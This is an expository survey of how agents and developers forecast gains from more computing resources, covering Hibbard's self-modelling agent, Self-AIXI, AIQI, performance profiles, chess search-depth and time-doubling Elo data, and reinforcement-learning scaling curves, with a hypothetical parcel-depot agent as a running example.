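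The difference of 0.2 between buying and sorting is the benefit of buying now, assuming the agent would otherwise buy at the next step. To find out what the processor is worth, an owner has to compare buying it with never buying it, and that difference is 2. To learn this difference, the agent needs a record of long periods without a purchase.

Coincidences are harder to handle when the agent has only a few upgrades on record. If the depot introduced clearer labels the same week the agent got its processor, "the processor added 2" and "the labels added 2" explain the record equally well. Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, so a small difference in length could decide between them. With the first explanation, it might expect another 2 from a third processor, and with the second it would expect no gain. An agent that kept both explanations and weighted them equally would expect 1,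 and would have some indication that the forecast was uncertain.

The observed values also depend on how the agent used its earlier upgrades. Suppose the parcel agent gets 0.7 per step with its old hardware, or 7 over ten steps. Installing a new processor takes one step, after which the agent can either plan its routes, for 0.9 per step, or work inefficiently, for 0.3. If it did each half the time during the trials, it averaged 0.6 per step, so the observed value of the upgrade is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, which is less than 7. If it had always planned its routes, the upgrade would have been worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent will reject a good upgrade unless its program can separate the value of the processor from the value of how it was used.

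The agent's prediction for a much larger upgrade depends on its prior, which is its initial preference for short programs. Suppose the observed value was 4 with one processor and 5 with two, and the agent is considering eight. If every doubling adds 1, the value with eight is 7. If each new processor adds half as much as the one before, it is about 6.0. If each new processor closes a sixth of the remaining gap to the maximum of 10, it is about 8.3. All three rules fit both observations exactly, so the agent will choose the one with the shortest program.

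Hibbard proposes guiding this choice with built-in functions for physical, economic and social processes known to apply to the world. A program can call these functions without their definitions counting towards its length. If a built-in logarithm makes the doubling rule 20 bits shorter, that rule's score rises by a factor of about a million relative to the other rules. Good built-in functions could greatly improve the forecast, but the improvement would come from the designers' knowledge, not the agent's experience.

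As with the environment model, the agent lacks the resources for a full search for the best program. Hibbard limits the search to programs with a fixed amount of memory and loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, so that every program finishes, but he says that finding the optimal models still takes resources "far beyond any system that can actually be constructed". The agent must use the best program it can find, and it may find a better one after an upgrade. Buying a processor can therefore change the agent's forecast for the next processor before any new results arrive.

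Hibbard offers no proof that the learned values will be accurate. His proposition about agents that never modify themselves doesn't apply here, because it assumes enough resources for the full calculation. At best, he expects the value model to be "probably approximately accurate". A long enough history might in theory lead to the true model of the world, but he considers this too slow to matter.

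Hibbard's 2014 and 2015 papers report no experiments with the agent, and according to the book, any implementation would have to approximate the agent's equations. The closest working system he names is a DeepMind program that learned to play seven Atari video games. It started with no information except the goal of maximizing its score, and it did better than earlier computer systems on six of the games and better than human experts on three. This shows that a program can learn useful action values from experience. But the actions were moves in a game, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could learn the value of more computing power.

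### Self-AIXI

The best-known theoretical agent that learns about itself is Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It is based on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and searches through all possible courses of action after every observation. Self-AIXI avoids this search by learning to predict its own actions.

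The agent keeps a weighted collection of possible environments and another of possible policies. It gives the most weight to the policies that have best predicted its past actions. For each possible next action, it calculates the expected value of taking it and then acting as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest value, which becomes new evidence about its policy.

For example, suppose a position offers a good move worth 1 and a bad move worth 0. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would choose the good move with probability 0.6, it values the position at 0.6. When it reaches the position, it compares the moves and takes the good one, which raises its estimate for similar positions. Over time, it learns to predict the improvements it makes.

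Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the value Self-AIXI achieves and the value AIXI would achieve goes to zero. The proof requires that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, and that a technical condition limits how much worse the agent does after actions it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that this condition holds except in unusual cases. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regard such assumptions as unjustified. They add occasional random actions to Self-AIXI and prove, without the technical condition, that it comes within a fixed margin of the best possible value. The agent still needs to explore, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes in its summary of Self-AIXI.

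Self-AIXI doesn't address growing resources because, like the agent in Hibbard's proposition about self-modification, it already has enough computing power for its full calculation. Its list of possible actions is also fixed.

Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation that can run on a real computer. It estimates the value of actions by simulating 500 continuations per decision. In these simulations, the ordinary version chooses its own moves at random, while the self-modeling version predicts them from its past behavior. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps of a single 10,000-step run in each environment.

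| Environment | Random moves in the simulations | Predicted moves in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three environments and made no significant difference in the other two. The ordinary version can also reach optimal performance with more computation and data, so in these tests a self-model partly made up for limited resources. With only one run per environment, the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Both versions always had 500 simulations per decision, so neither could learn how valuable more simulations would be.

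### Predicting returns directly

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, is closer to Hibbard's design, although their paper doesn't cite him. AIQI has no environment model. It inserts the returns that followed its past actions into its history and learns to predict the return of the next action. A return here is discounted utility multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike Hibbard's agent, AIQI waits a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, before it records a return.

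This prevents the early mistakes in the example of the upgrade whose benefits come late. With a horizon of 66 steps, AIQI records a return of about 0.51 for the upgrade and 0.40 for carrying on. It has no figure for the upgrade until those steps are over, while Hibbard's agent has a misleading one after the first step. But a horizon that is too short causes a permanent error. With nine steps, the return is about 0.239 for the upgrade and 0.245 for carrying on, so the upgrade will look worse however often the agent tries it. With Hibbard's method, the observed values would become accurate as the record grew.

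AIQI combines many possible predictors and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally chooses at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with strict enough settings, the value of its policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value and stays there. For a margin of 0.1 with γ = 0.9, their conditions allow at most one random choice in 1,000 steps and require a horizon of at least 66 steps, at least 1,000 levels for rounding the returns, and at least 104 steps between the returns that any one predictor receives.

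These settings would make learning about upgrades very slow. If an upgrade is one of ten possible actions and the agent acts randomly once every 1,000 steps, it will randomly try that upgrade about once every 10,000 steps. The theorem describes what happens eventually, without bounding how long it takes. Random exploration is also dangerous if the agent cannot undo an upgrade. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents die with certainty if they satisfy strict forms of asymptotic optimality, which require them to converge to the optimal policy in every environment.

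The proof also assumes that one predictor in the collection correctly predicts AIQI's own returns. These returns depend on AIQI's choices, which depend on the predictors. Kim and Lee show that such a collection exists if the predictors can consult the kind of coin-tossing oracle described earlier, but a real computer has no such oracle. As with Self-AIXI, the theory assumes an ideal learner, so more hardware would not make the agent learn better.

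Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail to find a good policy when another policy produced its history, even in environments where some agent could learn to act optimally from the same history. AIQI learns the value of each action under the policy that produced the history, and its own later behavior may differ from that policy. Hibbard's agent could make the same mistake in its second stage, when it learns from forced upgrades, as in the example of the processor that was worth 5.4 during the trials and 8.1 with better use. The designers can reduce the problem by forcing only the upgrade and letting the agent choose its other actions. Even then, the early trials will reflect how the agent used the hardware before it learned to use it well.

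## Measuring how results improve with time to think

A developer can run one program many times with different amounts of computing time instead of waiting to see the effect of each upgrade to an agent. This works best with an anytime algorithm, which produces a usable answer soon after it starts and keeps improving that answer until stopped. For example, a route planner is an anytime algorithm if it begins with any complete route and keeps shortening it. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in the late 1980s.

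### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a table that shows how good an algorithm's answers are after different amounts of computing time. To build one, a developer chooses a measure of quality, runs the algorithm on a sample of typical problems and averages the quality of its answers at fixed times. Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory in the 1990s, also described profiles that list the probability of each level of quality instead of the average.

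Suppose the parcel agent decides each morning which parcels go on which van, and a plan's quality is the share of parcels that arrive on time. The developer runs the planner on records from 100 mornings, 50 quiet and 50 busy.

| Computing time | Quiet mornings | Busy mornings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 seconds | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 seconds | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

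The developer can use this table to predict the benefit of faster hardware. A processor that runs the planner twice as fast will plan as well in two seconds as the old one did in four. If the agent has two seconds to plan, the new processor is worth 0.15 per morning on average. The developer doesn't need to work out which better plans it will find, because the old processor already found them when it had four seconds. The table doesn't cover a processor four times as fast, because nobody ran the planner for eight seconds.

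A performance profile is more accurate if it accounts for progress so far. For example, an agent may see after two seconds that its plan has a quality of either 0.9 or 0.5. Two more seconds would add nothing in the first case and 0.3 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely and the delay reduces utility by 0.1, an agent that always continues gains 0.05 on average, while one that continues only when the quality is 0.5 gains 0.10.

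A performance profile tree records how the quality of a result changes throughout a calculation. Each branching point is a quality reached at a certain time, and its branches show how often each later quality followed. In *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, Larson and Sandholm (2004) tested these trees on data from two real-world domains. The trees led to significantly better decisions about when to stop than other well-known techniques. But a detailed tree needs a lot of data. With four levels of quality and three checkpoints, there are 64 possible paths, so 100 practice problems provide an average of fewer than two per path.

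In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) criticize existing methods for relying on too much preparation. Their method predicts an algorithm's further progress while the algorithm is running. This suits an agent that meets an unfamiliar problem, but a prediction from a few early results depends heavily on the assumed shape of the improvement curve.

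### Houdini against itself

Chess programs are anytime algorithms too. A typical program searches one ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player), then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last search it completed. Researchers can stop it at a fixed depth and let it play against a copy that searches deeper. If the deeper copy scores a share *s* of the points, with half a point for a draw, its lead in Elo points is

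D = 400 log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 0.64, for example, means a lead of 100 points.

Hibbard's chess example of a curve an agent could learn comes from Diogo Ferreira's *The Impact of Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013). Ferreira had the program Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20 plies and converted the scores to Elo differences. An extra ply added about 142 points when measured against depth 6, 86.5 against depth 13 and 66 against depth 20.

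A forecaster who extrapolated from the results up to depth 13 would have predicted at least twice the measured gain from the next seven plies. The seven matches between neighboring depths, from 6 against 7 to 12 against 13, add up to about 1,000 points, or 143 per ply, so at the same rate another seven plies would add another 1,000. The seven matches between neighboring depths from 13 to 20 add up to only about 440 points, or 63 per ply, and the direct match between depths 13 and 20 gave about 495. The forecast implied that the depth-13 player would score 0.3% of the points in the direct match, but it scored about 5.5%.

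Earlier results had partly supported a constant rate of improvement. In Ken Thompson's experiments with the program Belle, each extra ply from 3 to 9 added about 200 rating points. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that several experiments had found a constant improvement, with the deeper program scoring roughly 80% against one that searched a ply less, a lead of about 240 points. In Othello and checkers, however, each additional ply helped less than the one before. Most of the chess matches were too short to settle the question. Heinz (2000) ran much longer matches, totalling 17,150 games, between versions of the program Fritz 6 searching 5 to 12 plies deep, and showed with 95% confidence that returns diminish in chess as well.

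A deeper search can improve a chess program's result only if it changes the move. Steenhuisen (2005) ran the program Crafty to depths of up to 20 plies and found that the chance of discovering a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and falls faster in positions near the end of the game. Guid and Bratko (2007) analyzed more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three programs. They found that how returns diminish also depends on the value of the position and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, which estimates who is ahead. The relationship between search depth and results therefore has to be measured again for a program with a new evaluation function.

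### A better curve for the same data

A forecaster can allow for diminishing returns by choosing a curve that flattens. *Diminishing return*, a forum discussion started by the chess programmer Ed Schröder, contains an example. Daniel Shawul ran his program Scorpio at depths from 6 to 15 plies. The gain per ply fell from 154 rating points at the start to about 70 at the end. The ratings closely followed the formula 1037 ln(d) − 2397, where *d* is the depth and ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, an extra ply adds roughly 1037/d points, so each ply adds less than the one before, but the rating never stops rising.

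We can use the same data to test how well this curve forecasts. Scorpio gained 525 points between depths 6 and 10. A straight line through those two results predicts another 656 points by depth 15, and a logarithmic curve predicts 417. The measured gain was 418. For Houdini, the logarithmic curve through depths 6 and 13 predicts a gain of 1,000 × ln(20/13) / ln(13/6), or about 557 points, by depth 20. That forecast is still too high, but it is much closer to 440 or 495 than the original forecast of 1,000.

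### Why the two Houdini figures differ

Chance alone could explain the 55-point gap between the direct match, which gave 495 points, and the separate matches, which add up to 440. Dividing 24,000 games evenly among all pairings of 15 depths gives slightly more than 200 games per match. If about half the games between neighboring depths end in draws, each of those matches has a standard error of about 17 points, and the sum of seven has a standard error of about 45. The direct match has a standard error of about 40, because near a score of 95% a small change in the score means a large change in Elo. The standard error of the difference is then about 60 points, slightly more than the gap itself.

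Draws can also cause a real difference. They keep the score of a close match near one half, so the score understates the stronger player's advantage. Suppose a player that searches one ply deeper wins 30% of the games, draws 60% and loses 10%. Its score is 0.6, which corresponds to 70.4 Elo points, and four such steps add up to 282. If the ratio of wins to losses triples at every step, a player that searches four plies deeper wins 81 games for every loss. Under a common model in which draws become rarer as the players become less equal, this player wins 71.6% of the games and draws 27.5%, which corresponds to 306 points.

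Other data show a difference in the opposite direction. rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of computer-chess tests, includes matches in which Stockfish 9, another leading program, played against itself. Its gains from three successive doublings of thinking time, measured in separate matches, add up to 286 Elo points, but a direct match at eight times the thinking time showed a gain of only 253. Elo differences therefore add up only approximately, and forecasters should specify which match they are predicting.

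### From depth to computing power

Nobody can buy a ply directly. The extra computing needed for one depends on the effective branching factor *b*, which is the number of positions searched at one depth divided by the number searched at the depth before. Each ply multiplies the work by *b*, which is the same as log₂ b doublings, so

Elo per doubling = Elo per ply / log₂ b

The forum discussion *Branching Factor of top engines* reports an average branching factor of 1.89 for Houdini 1.5a over plies 13 to 19. At this rate, searching seven plies deeper takes about 86 times as much computation. The 63 points per ply from Ferreira's neighboring matches then correspond to about 68 points per doubling of computation, and the 71 points per ply from the direct match correspond to about 77. These are estimates, since the branching factor comes from 24 test positions and ranged from 1.52 to 2.47 across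 individual plies.

The same gain per ply can mean very different gains per doubling of computing power, depending on the program's branching factor. A gain of 63 points per ply would be 94 points per doubling with a branching factor of 1.59, which the contributor measured for Stockfish 3, but only 40 with a factor of 3.01, typical of a strong program from around 2000. Schröder avoided this conversion by timing his own program, ProDeo. Searching 15 plies instead of 14 took almost exactly twice as long and gained 93 points, though over only 101 games.

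Depth is also a poor way to compare different programs. In a 100-game match at 8 plies, Komodo 8 scored 55% against the much older AnMon 5.10, searching an average of 17,000 positions per move while AnMon searched 830,000. With equal time, Komodo scored 99.5 points out of 100. At 4 plies, ProDeo scored 92% against the far stronger Stockfish 8, because Stockfish skips so many moves in a shallow search. An agent that replaced its search program could not assume that searching to the same depth would still give equally good results.

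### Doubling the thinking time

Matches at different time limits measure the effect of computing power directly. For Stockfish 9, rebel13.nl reports a gain of 109 points from doubling the time for 40 moves from 15 to 30 seconds. The gain from doubling falls to 83 points when starting from one minute and 66 from two minutes. Starting from 5, 10 and 20 minutes, it is 46, 52 and 45 points. The last two figures come from 100 games each and have standard errors of about 20 points, so they are too imprecise to show whether the gain has stopped falling.

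A contributor to *Elo points gain from doubling time* proposed a formula based on several versions of the chess engine Komodo. Under this formula, doubling the time per move adds 100 × t^(−0.15) Elo points, where *t* is the number of seconds per move. Each tenfold increase in *t* therefore reduces the gain from doubling by about 29%.

A longer series of Komodo matches in *Doubling of time control* covers eight doublings, starting from 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. The first doubling added 144 points and the eighth added 51, with a total gain of 766 over all eight. The first four added 490, so a straight-line forecast would have predicted another 490 from the last four, but they added 276.

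One participant fitted these results with a curve in which the score against the starting version approaches a ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 99.3%, which he estimated from the same data, reduces the curve's result after eight doublings from 961 Elo points to 785. With the lower ceiling, the curve predicts gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points from the next four doublings, but the Komodo matches don't test that prediction.

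The Stockfish project's *Useful data* page reports much larger samples, from matches of about 72,000 games each between Stockfish 17 and the older Stockfish 14. At the faster of two speeds, with openings that give one side an advantage, Stockfish 17 led by 165 points when both had equal time. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as long, Stockfish 17 trailed by 18. Doubling its time three times therefore improved Stockfish 14's result by 183 points, an average of 61 per doubling. The next table gives this average for both speeds and two sets of openings.

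| Stockfish 14's starting time per game | Openings | Elo per doubling | Game-pair points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | More even | 41 | 64 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 39 | 57 |
| 60 seconds | More even | 21 | 52 |

The last column uses a different scale. The programs play each opening twice with the colors reversed, and the scale compares the pairs that one side wins with the pairs it loses. A pair won by 2–0 counts double, and pairs that end 1–1 don't count:

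Game-pair points = 100 log₁₀((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½))

With the more even openings, the Elo gain per doubling falls by about half between the faster and the slower speed, while the game-pair gain falls by only about a fifth. Much of the apparent fall in returns therefore comes from the choice of scale. Adam Hair's *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* reports a similar effect for the program Gaviota, whose gain per doubling falls much less if draws don't count. Ordinary scores are better for an owner who cares about tournament points, since draws count towards the result, but the game-pair scale is more informative about whether the program still finds better moves.

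The choice of openings may also explain some conflicting opinions. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims without data that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Stockfish 14's third doubling did add only 12 Elo points with the more even openings and the slower speed, but it added 42 with unbalanced openings. Kai Laskos had earlier predicted a rating at which Komodo would stop gaining from extra time, but in 2020 he withdrew his general statements about the gain per doubling because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and the rating method.

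Extra processors can help less than extra time. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish gained 179 points from running eight threads in parallel and 218 from having eight times as long with one thread. Stockfish also uses memory to store positions it has already examined. When this store was cut from 64 megabytes to 1, Stockfish lost 48 points in 60-second games and about 94 in 240-second games. Increasing it from 64 to 256 megabytes made no measurable difference in the longer games. The value of an upgrade therefore depends on which resource is scarce, and extra time can make memory scarce.

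A new program can help more than any of these changes. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well at the faster speed, and about 16 times as much at the slower one. These ratios don't depend on the rating scale. An owner can use them to compare the price of new software with the price of hardware that would produce the same speedup.

### What makes chess easier to measure

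Chess has a fixed goal, and the rules determine who has won. An agent that runs a depot, manages money or does research often has to balance several goals, and its owner may not learn until much later whether a decision was good. Even the parcel planner's profile depends on the developer being able to tell from a recorded morning which parcels would have arrived on time under a different plan.

Chess games are also easy to repeat. A program can start from the same position thousands of times, and a loss does no damage. According to the *Stockfish FAQ*, measuring the Elo difference between top programs accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games. A comparison that took the parcel agent 10,000 working days would last more than 27 years. Larger effects take fewer trials to detect, but the depot's customers and equipment could still change before the agent had finished.

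A chess developer can also hold the opponent's resources constant, which matters because a player's advantage shrinks if its rivals upgrade too. On a rating list that tested all its programs at two speeds, Stockfish 9 was rated 3475 at the faster speed and 3480 when all the programs had five times as long. Houdini 6 went from 3457 to 3440. Similarly, if a trading agent and its competitors all doubled their computing power at the same time, the agent might see little of the gain it had measured when only it upgraded.

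Finally, a chess program with more time still chooses among the same legal moves, whereas an agent with more money or memory may be able to do work that it could not do at all before. A smooth curve through the agent's earlier results might fail to predict the resulting jump. The measurements above also vary only the program's thinking time, but learned players such as AlphaZero can improve through more training as well.

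## Forecasting gains from more training compute

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its choices) to make rewarded actions more likely. More training usually improves the agent, but large runs are expensive, so developers try to forecast their results from small runs.

### From small runs to a large one

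Developers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. If a model uses *M* FLOP on each observation and trains on *D* observations, the total is C = M × D. A budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP pays for a billion observations if the model uses 10⁸ FLOP on each, or for 100 million if the model is ten times larger. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Choose several small budgets, such as 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP.
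2. Tune the training settings at each budget. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move in each update, and the batch size, which is the number of observations used for each update.
3. Train models of several sizes at each budget and keep the best result. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large sees too few observations.
4. Fit a curve to the best results and extend it to the larger budget. Extend the trends in settings and model size in the same way.
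5. Train an agent at the larger budget and compare its result with the forecast.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle et al., 2026) criticizes earlier studies of game-playing agents for leaving out the fifth step. Without that step, a developer knows only that the curve matches the runs used to draw it.

### Why reward is hard to extrapolate

When language models learn to predict text, the part of their error that training can remove roughly follows a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. If a tenfold increase in compute cuts this part of the error by 20%, the next tenfold increase cuts what remains of it by another 20%.

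Rewards don't rise as regularly with training compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but it needs little more skill to average 15 or 20. Its average can therefore rise slowly and then quickly, even if it learns at a steady rate.

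The curve also depends on how many points the designer awards. If the bonus for finishing were 100 points instead of 10, the curve for the same series of agents would rise much more sharply. Many scores also have a maximum. A success rate can't exceed 1, so a power law that keeps growing must eventually stop fitting it.

### Ratings for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

In two-player games, researchers can replace the reward with an Elo rating. By the formula used for the chess matches, a straight line in Elo corresponds to a power law. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds *c* points to the rating, the ratio of two agents' expected scores is (Cᵢ/Cⱼ)^α, where α = c/400. The expected score of agent *i* against agent *j* is therefore

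1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α)

In 2021, Andy Jones found roughly straight lines of this kind for agents that learned Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The agents used AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games.

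In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times and calculated ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Although Pentago offers up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven, the exponent was 0.55 for both. They also calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's ratings, higher than Jones's two-thirds rule implies.

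| Game | Exponent α | Elo points from 10 times the compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, from Jones's ratings | 1.3 | 520 | 0.71 |
| Hex, from the two-thirds rule | 1.0 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 0.59 |

Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex differs. The cause may be the games or the networks. Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. A developer who had used the Hex exponent to forecast gains in Connect Four would have predicted more than twice the actual gain.

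The straight lines also end as agents approach perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly, so more compute could barely improve them. Neumann and Gros left these agents out when they fitted their line for network size. A developer who had trained only smaller agents would have seen no sign of this limit in the ratings and would have needed to know about it from the game itself.

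Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size grows with training compute, roughly in proportion to C^0.62. Extending this trend to the budgets of the original AlphaZero programs suggests that their networks should have been up to 100 times larger. But those programs played chess, shogi and Go with a different type of network, and nobody trained the larger ones to check. Larger networks also need more compute to run, which leaves less for searching moves if run-time compute is fixed. When all the Connect Four agents had the same run-time compute, larger networks stopped helping beyond a certain size for this reason.

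### Intrinsic performance

Most agents don't play against an opponent. Hilton and colleagues deal with irregular rewards by measuring performance in units of compute. They use a family of models of different sizes, all trained in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in this family to the same average reward. They average the reward over several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

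Suppose a family has two sizes of model, with these average rewards:

| Training compute | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 12 | 16 |

The large model reaches a reward of 8 after 10 units of compute. The small model reaches 8 after only 5 units, so the large model's intrinsic performance at 10 units is 5. The small model's intrinsic performance at 10 units is 10, because no run using less compute reaches the same reward. The large model's intrinsic performance at 100 units is 100.

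The best model at each budget has, by definition, an intrinsic performance *I* equal to its compute *C*, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. This would hold even if the best rewards were 5, 8, 9 and 1,000, so it doesn't show how quickly reward grows.

What Hilton and colleagues had to discover by experiment was how intrinsic performance depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of interactions with the environment *E*. Their results closely followed

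I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where N₀, E₀, *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each environment, and 1/β = 1/a + 1/b. If interactions are unlimited, the second term disappears and performance depends only on the size of the model. If the model is extremely large, the first term disappears. The formula implies that the best model size is proportional to C^(1/(1 + a/b)). This exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for three games that included StarPilot, and about 0.76 for a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as many interactions.

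To convert intrinsic performance back to reward, the developer needs a second mapping, *f*, which gives the intrinsic performance for each reward, so that f(R) = I. Hilton and colleagues fit *f* together with the constants and assume only that it never decreases. In the example, f(10) = 10 and f(16) = 100. A budget of 1,000 units will give an intrinsic performance of 1,000, but no agent in the table has reached that level, so the developer can't tell whether the reward will be 17 or 40. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot extrapolate to unobserved levels of performance.

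Researchers can still use intrinsic performance to forecast how much training a different model would need to reach a result already observed. For StarPilot, the fitted formula implies that an infinitely wide network would match the final result of the largest trained model after about half as many interactions. Researchers can also use intrinsic performance to express the value of a better training method as a multiple of compute, much like the time ratios for different versions of Stockfish.

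In some environments, a score does follow a power law, which makes the second mapping a simple formula. In the game CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails. Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes is roughly proportional to I^(−0.40) in the game's easy mode. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its ratio is 0.111. If the law continues to hold, ten times the compute reduces this to 0.044, for a success rate of about 95.8%, and 100 times reduces it to 0.018, for about 98.3%. The first tenfold increase therefore adds 5.8 percentage points to the success rate, and the second adds 2.5.

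### Curves with a ceiling

A developer can also keep the original score and choose a curve that levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use this one for language models that learn to solve math problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, *A* is the ceiling, *K* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. The curve is shaped like a stretched S when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

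On small runs, such a curve can look like a power law. Suppose the developer of the parcel agent trains it with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of compute and measures the share of parcels it sorts correctly. One possible fit is the power law 1 − 0.8 × C^(−0.15), where C is the compute used and each doubling of it removes about 10% of the errors. Another is the saturating curve 0.6 / (1 + (2.5/C)^0.72), which has a ceiling of 0.6.

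| Training compute | Measured | Power law | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.279 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.414 | 0.419 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.472 | 0.475 |
| 32 | – | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| 160 | – | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| 1,600 | – | 0.736 | 0.594 |

Both curves fit every measurement to within 0.006. At 100 times the compute of the largest run, the power law predicts a gain of about 0.26 over the agent trained with 16 units, while the saturating curve predicts about 0.12. If a gain of 0.2 would just cover the cost of that run, the developer should go ahead under the power law's forecast but not under the saturating curve's.

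A saturating curve doesn't determine the forecast either, because the small runs barely constrain its ceiling. The curve 0.8 / (1 + (7.2/C)^0.52) has a ceiling of 0.8 and is within about 0.012 of all five measurements. It predicts 0.755 at 1,600 units, even higher than the power law's prediction. If the measurements could be off by 0.01 or 0.02, the developer has no good reason to prefer any of these curves over the others.

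Khatri and colleagues encountered the same problem with real data. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour) to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held out of training. A power law fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours implied a ceiling of 1.0, although the model was leveling off near 0.65. Leaving out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 in both cases. Far beyond the midpoint *K*, the two formulas become almost the same, and the power law gave the right ceiling when fitted only to later results, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. But by 60,000 GPU-hours, a developer has already used most of the compute for a run of this length.

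The saturating curve predicted the second half of this run closely. It also worked for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, for which Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 45,000. However, these tests went only two to three times beyond the fitted range, and most of the improvement had already happened within that range. The published constants imply that the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, while Scout went from 90% to 98% between 16,000 and 45,000. The tests are good evidence that the curve can be used to estimate a ceiling when performance is already near it, but they don't show that it could do so from the first tenth of a run.

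Each curve also applies to only one training method. Khatri and colleagues compared many variants and found that some changes only speed up learning, while others change the ceiling. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger batch slowed learning but raised the ceiling. With 768 answers per update, the model made half of its gain within about 2,500 GPU-hours and had a ceiling of 0.610. With the larger batch used in the longest run, reaching the halfway point took about 10,900 GPU-hours, but the ceiling was 0.645. A developer who compared the two after a short run would have chosen the smaller batch, despite its lower ceiling.

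A curve can't predict a breakdown in training. One widely used method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when the length limit cut off too many of the model's answers. At the smaller batch size, training usually deteriorated once 10–15% of answers were cut off, so Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring that share.

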